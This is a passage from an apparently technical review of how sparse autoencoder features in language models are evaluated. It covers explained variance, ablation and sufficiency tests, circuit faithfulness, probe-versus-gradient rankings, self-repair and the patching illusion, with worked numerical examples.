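Explained variance weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so a single direction can dominate the measure. Many language models have such a direction because, at certain tokens, often the first in a text, a few entries of the activation take enormous values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in the middle layers of ten models, the direction of greatest variation accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

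Let p be that direction's share of the variance. The unexplained share U then splits exactly:

U = p · U_1 + (1 − p) · U_rest

U_1 is the unexplained share of the variance along the dominant direction, and U_rest is the unexplained share of the remaining variance. The SAEs reconstructed the dominant direction almost perfectly, so U_1 is close to zero and U_rest is about U/(1 − p). For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. This unexplained share is about 890 times as large as the unexplained share of the total variance.

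Not all SAEs have this problem. For Gemma Scope, the family of SAEs that Smith and colleagues used, U_rest was typically only a few per cent larger than U. It was typically about twice U for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times U for Qwen Scope. Removing the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths reduced Qwen Scope's ratio of U_rest to U to about 1.03.

The dominant direction can also make an ablation test misleading. Some SAEs build this direction from several features that each point partly elsewhere, with the other parts cancelling out. Suppose two features contribute (1, 1) and (1, −1), which add up to (2, 0). Removing the first leaves (1, −1), so the ablation introduces a component of −1 in a direction where the activation had none. Keeping the error term doesn't prevent this, because an error-preserving ablation subtracts the same contribution.

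Features in such a group can look very important. In the five most affected models, the paper ranked features by how much removing them harmed the model's predictions. An average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A feature set chosen for its large ablation effect may therefore be an accident of one training run. In an existing SAE, a researcher can guard against this by excluding features whose directions have a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with the dominant direction.

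The paper's more thorough remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. This reconstructed more of the activation, lowering U_rest by 0.8% to 33.9% depending on the model, but it barely affected how well concepts could be decoded from a small set of features. On four text-classification tasks, the average accuracy of probes on 20 features changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

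### Lower explained variance, better predictions

Explained variance and the model's predictions can even move in opposite directions. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) note that much of what a layer contains comes from earlier layers. They fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one. They then train the later layer's SAE, which they call a residualized SAE, only on what the map misses, and add the map's prediction back to reconstruct the activation.

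Poduval and colleagues trained SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, with between 40 and 320 active features. Ordinary SAEs explained 82.3% to 90.2% of the variance, and residualized ones explained 78.0% to 86.4%. They then replaced the activations at all four layers with reconstructions and measured the model's next-token loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. When every SAE received activations from an unaltered run, the residualized SAEs gave a lower loss than the ordinary ones at every sparsity level. Their best loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unaltered model.

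The results were more mixed when each replacement affected the inputs of the next. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when very few features could be active, and residualized ones did better with 160 or 320 active features. On Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active features, ordinary SAEs raised the loss by 1.591 to 2.371 and residualized SAEs by 0.743 to 1.093, depending on the spacing between layers. The comparison isn't quite even, because a residualized reconstruction of a later layer also uses the features of earlier ones.

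The residualized features were usually better for decoding too. On Gemma, probes on the best five features reached an accuracy of 0.901, compared with 0.865 for ordinary SAEs. But ordinary SAEs usually scored higher in the spurious correlation removal test on Pythia. Chanin's doubts about that benchmark make this exception hard to interpret.

Residualizing can also keep a concept out of an SAE's features. If the model detects harmful intent at an early layer and only carries that information forward, the linear map will supply it at the later layer, so the later SAE does not need to encode it. A feature set from that SAE could then fail a sufficiency test even though the full reconstruction contains the concept.

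### What explained variance can guarantee

A high explained variance limits how much an SAE can have lost. If 5% of the variance is unexplained, the SAE can't have completely missed any direction that holds more than 5% of the variance. But many concepts account for less variance than that, so the SAE could still have missed them completely.

Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts are equally common and that their average activations differ by a vector δ. This difference contributes ‖δ‖²/4 to the variance. If the total variance is 100 and δ has length 1, the contribution is 0.25. If the activations within each class have a standard deviation of 0.1 along δ, that adds another 0.01. The direction then accounts for 0.26% of the variance, yet a linear probe can separate the classes almost perfectly, because their averages are ten standard deviations apart.

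An SAE could miss this direction entirely and still explain 99.7% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructed only this direction would preserve the concept perfectly but explain just 0.26% of the variance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a less extreme case with artificial activations, where SAEs explained most of the variance but missed most of the true directions.

Explained variance is also an average over the text a researcher measures it on. General web text contains few jailbreaks, so an SAE could reconstruct them badly without lowering the average much. Measuring explained variance separately on harmful and harmless prompts would reveal a large gap in reconstruction quality, but it would still weight each direction by its variance. To find out whether the reconstruction preserves harmful intent, a researcher has to train one probe on the original activations x and another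 on the reconstructions x̂, then compare them on prompts where the familiar cues no longer work.

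## The same two tests when the model's behaviour is the measure

A probe can show that harmful intent is decodable from S, or that it stays decodable without S, but the model may never use what the probe finds. To test whether it does, researchers make the same edits to the activation, run the later layers on the result, and measure the model's behaviour. For harmful intent, the measure m could be the log-probability that the reply begins with a refusal minus the log-probability that it begins with an offer to help. A behavioural sufficiency test keeps S, holds everything else at its average, and checks how much of m remains. A behavioural ablation test subtracts x_S and checks how much of m is lost.

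The later layers act like a frozen probe, because nobody retrains them on edited activations. An edit can change m by removing information or by producing an activation that the later layers handle badly. To limit the second effect, many experiments replace values with their averages instead of zeros. They also compare the damage with a floor, such as the damage from replacing the whole activation with its average.

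If a researcher edits only one token, the model may still get the concept in other ways. Attention can bring it in from unedited tokens, and later layers can rebuild it, as an astronomy model did with an erased property of galaxies. Either would make S look unnecessary in an ablation test. In a sufficiency test, either would make S look sufficient when the model was getting the concept from somewhere else.

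### Completing a name from reconstructions

Behavioural tests are easiest to interpret on a task researchers already understand, such as GPT-2 Small's completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". A 2022 study led by Kevin Wang traced the attention heads involved. Some detect that John appears twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name. Makelov and colleagues edited whole groups of heads with a shared role, because the information has to pass through them. Their measure m, the log-probability of the right name minus that of the repeated name, averages about 3.3 in the unedited model.

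Their two tests treat the SAE's whole reconstruction as the feature set. Write x̄ for the average activation over the task's prompts. The scores are

sufficiency = m(x̂) / m(x)

necessity = 1 − |m(x̄ + e) − m(x̄)| / |m(x) − m(x̄)|

Suppose m is 3.3 normally, 0.3 when the whole activation is replaced by its average, and 0.9 when the error term is added back to that average. The error term then restores 0.6 of the 3.0 lost by averaging, so the necessity score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. A score of 1 would mean the error term does not help the model with the task.

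A low score could mean that the SAE is flawed or that no short list of features describes these activations. To tell these apart, Makelov and colleagues built a second dictionary from labels, with a feature for each possible correct name, each repeated name, and each order in which the names can appear. Each feature is the average activation over the prompts with that property, minus the overall average. Every reconstruction uses just three features, and these reconstructions scored well on both tests, so a short description does exist.

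SAEs trained on the task's own prompts also did well, but SAEs trained on general web text, as most published ones are, did not. In the 2024 preprint, the task-trained SAEs had looked significantly worse than the labelled dictionary, though not catastrophically so.

The team also tried to change which name the model produced by removing one feature from the activation and adding another. Standard SAEs were much worse at this than the labelled dictionary, but TopK SAEs trained on the task were competitive with it. SAEs with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones. Frozen SAEs came much closer to trained ones on the probing tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, so editing may be a harder test of a dictionary than probing. But in the preprint, the SAEs trained on web text edited no better than the frozen ones.

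One experiment in the preprint tests a set of interpreted features instead of the whole dictionary. The team matched each feature to a property of the prompt, such as "the right name is Mary", and counted the feature as interpretable if the F1 score between its firing and that property was at least 0.6. Keeping only these features often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. The first result is weaker than it looks because the team kept the interpretable features by subtracting the others from the raw activation, which leaves b + x_S + e and so includes the error term. The necessity scores suggest that the error terms of task-trained SAEs can't do much of the task alone, but these terms could still have supplied something that S lacked.

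These experiments also showed that SAEs can lack features for a concept that matters to behaviour because its vectors are slightly smaller than those of another, equally important concept. In one name mover head, removing either the right name or the repeated name changed m by about 0.5, but the SAEs found clear features for many of the right names and few of the repeated ones. The right names had slightly larger vectors. When the team artificially shrank those vectors, SAEs trained on the altered activations found more features for the repeated names.

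### Circuits and their error nodes

Marks and colleagues apply the two tests across a whole model at once. They treat every feature and every error term, at each place where they have an SAE, as a node in the model's computation. A circuit C is a chosen set of nodes. Their main task is to pick the right verb form after subjects such as "The athlete that the managers like", where m is the difference in log-probability between two forms of the verb. They estimate each node's effect on m from gradients and keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold. The score for a circuit is its faithfulness:

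faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average of m when every node outside C is set to its average value, m(∅) is the average when every node is set this way, and m(M) is the average for the unedited model. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance, so faithfulness is a behavioural sufficiency test. Completeness is the faithfulness of all the nodes outside C. It corresponds to the ablation test, and its ideal value is 0, despite the name.

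About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Reaching half the performance with individual neurons took around 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison favours the features, because each error node counts as a single node even though it is a vector with as many entries as the activation. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and they repeated the test without the error nodes. Replacing the error terms of the residual stream (the running total that each layer adds to, and where most of the SAEs discussed here sit) with their averages severely disrupted the model and limited the faithfulness that any number of features could reach. Doing the same to the error terms of attention and feed-forward outputs did less harm.

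The completeness results went the other way. Averaging just a few nodes of the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error term left in place. The features were therefore necessary, but without the error terms they weren't sufficient. (Both scores ignore the first third of the circuit, since features in early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.)

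The project that included Hua's probes on the error term followed this up on Gemma-2-2B, with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". When the team replaced the residual stream's error terms at the last token with their averages in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13. With those error terms still averaged, restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised faithfulness to between 0.8 and 0.9. Restoring a single feature for plural subjects at layer 18 was not enough, though the team had hoped it would be.

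Much of what the error terms contribute therefore seems to reach the output through ordinary features a few layers later. A concept could then be in the error term at layer 12 and in labelled features at layer 18, so a feature set would fail at layer 12 and pass at layer 18. It is still unclear whether the early error terms hold partly built versions of the later features, as the team hypothesised, or complete features that the early SAEs missed. The experiment can't distinguish the two, because restoring the later features bypasses the error terms in both cases.

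The project also exposed a weakness in the score. The team calculated faithfulness separately for each prompt and averaged the results. Suppose that on one prompt m is 0.6 for the full model, 0.5 with every node averaged and 1.5 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then (1.5 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.5) = 10, and a few prompts like this can inflate the average. When the team kept only the 16,433 prompts out of 50,538 where the model clearly preferred the right verb, the score of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. Few individual prompts scored near 0.526, because the circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest. The formula of Marks and colleagues divides one average by another, so tiny denominators affect it less, but it would also hide a split like this.

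*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) notes that editing features cannot change the error term, and treats the error's relative length, ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, as a limit on what feature experiments can establish. This length is as poor a guide here as explained variance, because even a short error term can carry a concept that determines the output.

### Features that a probe weights and features that an answer depends on

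Tiwari and colleagues compared the features that a probe reads with those that affect the model's answers. They gave the chat version of Gemma-2-9b factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Their truth probe still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 20 by |w·d_i|, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. A second ranking used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature's strength.

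The rankings had little in common. Of the top 100 features on each list, 12 appeared on both, compared with 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. The team then removed sets of features by error-preserving ablation and counted how many answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random features. The model always answered "True" or "False", so the flips weren't garbled output.

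The 27% comes from removing 54 shared features. Removing only 16 gives 13%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 6%. The gap was even smaller on statements not used in the ranking, at 12.2% against 8.5%. The next table gives the averages over five runs in which every set had 16 features.

| How the team chose the 16 features | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including strength | 17.6% |
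| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The first row complicates the claim in the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*. The procedure behind that row selects the features that contribute most to the probe's score, so it accounts for how strongly each feature fires as well as its direction. It didn't use the model's answers, yet it found the set with the largest effect on them. Projecting out the entire truth direction flipped a similar share, 18.1%. The experiment is good evidence against judging features by w·d_i alone, as Tiwari and colleagues conclude, but it doesn't show that this probe was detecting information the model doesn't use.

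Removing features can also flip answers without making the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, because the removal just took away evidence for "True". Larger sets did not always have larger effects. The share of answers that flipped peaked at 31% with 96 shared features. It dropped to 10% with all 126 because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so testing only the full set would have missed most of the effect.

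### Why an association does not determine the effect of an edit

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, gradients nearly always predicted the direction in which removing a feature would move the output, and probes usually failed to. They also prove that such failures are to be expected. Suppose the two entries of an activation are equal on every natural prompt, so x is always (t, t). If one model outputs the first entry and another outputs the second, their outputs agree on every natural prompt, so every correlation, class difference and probe weight is identical for both. But adding 1 to the first entry raises the first model's output by 1 and doesn't change the second's. No statistic computed from natural prompts can therefore distinguish the two models.

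By the theorem, this can happen whenever an edit moves activations in a direction along which natural activations don't vary. Guo and colleagues report that almost all of the typical edit lay outside the directions along which their prompts varied. But they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can vary in at most ten directions out of thousands, so nearly any edit would lie mostly outside them.

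Anyone with access to the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change to the activation in any direction. Guo and colleagues use them to split the gap between a probe's prediction and the first-order effect of an edit into three parts. One part arises when the output isn't a linear function of the activation. For example, if the output jumps from 0 to 1 when an entry passes 5, and the prompts have that entry at 0 or at 10, the slope across prompts is 0.1, but a small edit to the entry on any single prompt doesn't change the output. Another part arises when the edit changes different entries or tokens from the ones that vary with the probe's score, as in the example of (t, t).

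The third part appears when a feature is strong on exactly the prompts where the model is sensitive to it. Suppose a feature fires with strength 4 on a quarter of prompts, and the output changes one for one with its strength on those prompts and not at all on the others. The average strength is 1 and the average sensitivity is 0.25. Multiplying them gives an estimated drop in output of 0.25 when the feature is removed, but the true average drop is 1. This error is especially likely for features that fire rarely, as most SAE features do.

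Guo and colleagues then chose sets of up to ten features by their predicted effect and removed them on held-out prompts. These sets had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe weights in every combination of model and task, and larger effects than sets chosen by class difference in most. Tiwari and colleagues' gradient ranking did no better than alignment with the probe, but it used the gradient alone. Guo and colleagues multiply the gradient by the size of the edit, which for an ablation is the feature's strength, because removing an inactive feature has no effect however sensitive the model is to it. Their predictions are accurate only for moderate edits. When they amplified features to five times their maximum observed strength, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half.

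### Ablations against matched random sets

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tested how removing features affects Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on four tasks whose rules appear in the prompt: continuing a repeated sequence of random words, giving the label that goes with certain trigger words, applying a rule about fictional categories, and translating a word after a few examples. For each task, the study removed together the features that were active at the last token on at least 90% of prompts, while keeping the error term. As a control, it did the same with 20 matched random sets of features. The table gives accuracy in per cent on prompts that the unedited model always answered correctly.

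| Task | ReLU SAE: selected | ReLU SAE: random | TopK SAE: selected | TopK SAE: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sequence | 95.7 | 98.3 | 65.1 | 95.7 |
| Trigger words | 76.5 | 93.4 | 18.4 | 93.6 |
| Fictional rule | 71.3 | 94.4 | 47.1 | 95.7 |
| Translation | 89.9 | 98.7 | 72.9 | 98.2 |

A third SAE design brings the total to twelve comparisons, and removing the selected features did more damage in all of them. The sets were small, and the drop to 18.4% came from removing nine features.

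These results show that the model relied on the sets, but they give little evidence of what the sets represent. The selection rule only required features to be active nearly all the time, regardless of their labels, and such features might help the model produce any answer. The sets for different tasks also overlapped by up to 40%. Removing the set for one task and measuring accuracy on another would show how much of the damage was specific to the first task. The paper also found more generally that removing a given feature rarely pushed the output in a consistent direction across contexts, even when the feature had a clear label, which adds to the difficulty of determining what the sets represent.

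### Losing one behaviour and keeping another

The result of a behavioural test depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but left intact its comprehension of French and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A researcher who measured only production would have concluded that the feature carries French, while one who measured only comprehension would have concluded that it is irrelevant.

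This feature seems to help select the language the model writes in. That is consistent with *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), which changed one feature at one layer of two Gemma models and switched the language of the output in up to 90% of cases, while largely keeping its meaning. A feature that selects French needn't contain anything about French vocabulary or grammar.

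The distinction matters for safety because removing S could stop a model from giving dangerous instructions without removing the underlying information from the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) makes the general point that tests on outputs can't distinguish deleted features from suppressed ones, and proposes trying to restore the features inside the model instead. Similarly, removing the features labelled "harmful intent" might stop a model from refusing harmful requests without affecting its ability to identify them as harmful when asked, so a behavioural test of that concept needs to measure both refusal and identification.

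### Sufficient in most cases, necessary in few

Few studies run both behavioural tests on the same examples and report how often they agree. Huang and Wang (2026) did so in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, for models that take images as well as text. They tested directions derived from gradients and associated with words in the model's vocabulary, rather than SAE features, but the logic is the same. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag and asked for the country's capital. They also asked the same question with a plain grey image, and kept only the cases where the model was right with the flag and wrong with the grey image.

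In the run with the flag, the necessity test replaces the part of the activation along the country's directions with the corresponding part from the grey run. The directions are necessary if the answer becomes wrong. The sufficiency test does the reverse, inserting the country part from the flag run into the grey run, and the directions are sufficient if the answer becomes right.

With 35 directions per country, the insertion recovered about 85% of answers. The country part was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases. The results of the two tests were closer when Huang and Wang edited directions for the capital itself, where most parts that were necessary were also sufficient. They repeated the country test on nine models from three families, using 25 directions. In each family, the larger models needed the country part less often.

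Huang and Wang suggest that other components also support the original answer, the same kind of redundancy that makes the two tests disagree when a probe is the measure. The design adds to the asymmetry. In the grey run, nothing else in the activation points to a flag, so nothing competes with the inserted country. In the flag run, everything outside the chosen directions still comes from the real image, and the model may already have computed the capital in a part that the edit leaves alone. The 85% recovery rate therefore shows that the model can use the country part, but not how much it normally relies on it. The low necessity rate doesn't show that either, because later layers may have compensated for the loss.

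### Self-repair

The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small contains a clear case of self-repair, in which later components make up for a removal. The circuit has backup name movers, heads that do little of the copying in a normal run but take over when the main name movers are disabled. Suppose that the margin is 3, of which S contributes 2, and that removing S prompts backup heads to add 1.5. The margin then falls only to 2.5, so the ablation test measures a loss of 0.5 even though S normally contributes 2.

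Self-repair differs from redundancy at the edited layer, although both make S look unnecessary. With redundancy, x − x_S contains a second copy of the concept, which a retrained probe will detect. With self-repair, that probe may fail, because the later layers get the answer from other tokens or compute it again. One can also stop the later components from responding to the removal by holding them at their values from the unedited run. In the example, the loss would then be the full 2. However, this blocks every effect that S has through those components, so a set that works only by influencing later heads would appear to do nothing.

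This problem also affects sufficiency tests. If a reconstruction omits information the model needs, backup components may supply it, and the reconstruction will look sufficient when it isn't. Editing a whole group of heads at once, as Makelov and colleagues do, leaves fewer components free to compensate, but components later in the model still could.

### The patching illusion

Self-repair mostly hides effects, whereas the patching illusion creates them by making an edit work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. The three-entry example discussed by Lamsiyah and colleagues is a case of this illusion. Inputs A and B produce (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the output is the sum of the last two entries. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0) from A to B raised B's output to match A's.

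The same direction can pass both behavioural tests. Suppose S is a single feature that contributes (1, 1, 0) on input A and is off on input B, and b is zero. Keeping only S on input A gives (1, 1, 0), and the output is 1, as in the normal run. Subtracting S from A's activation gives (1, −1, 1), and the output falls to 0, the same as for input B. By these results, S is perfectly sufficient and perfectly necessary, even though the entry that normally produces the output isn't in S.

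The cause is the second entry, which is zero for both inputs only because the 1 from S cancels a −1 from the remaining features and the error term. Any edit to S alone breaks this cancellation and makes a normally zero entry nonzero. Keeping the error term doesn't solve the problem, and neither do matched random sets, unless they happen to break a similar cancellation. Training discourages features that need cancelling because they reduce sparsity, but they do occur, as with the groups of features that jointly build the dominant direction in some models.

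A researcher can look for the illusion by finding which part of x_S moves the output and checking whether the raw activation varies in that direction on natural prompts. Here, the effect comes entirely from the second entry, which never varies in the raw activation. The theorem of Guo and colleagues is also a reason for suspicion, because the edit (1, 1, 0) is not a multiple of (2, 0, 1), the only difference that these two inputs provide. A probe retrained after the removal would be another, because it could still separate (1, −1, 1) from (0, 0, 0) without error, although the model's output no longer distinguishes them.
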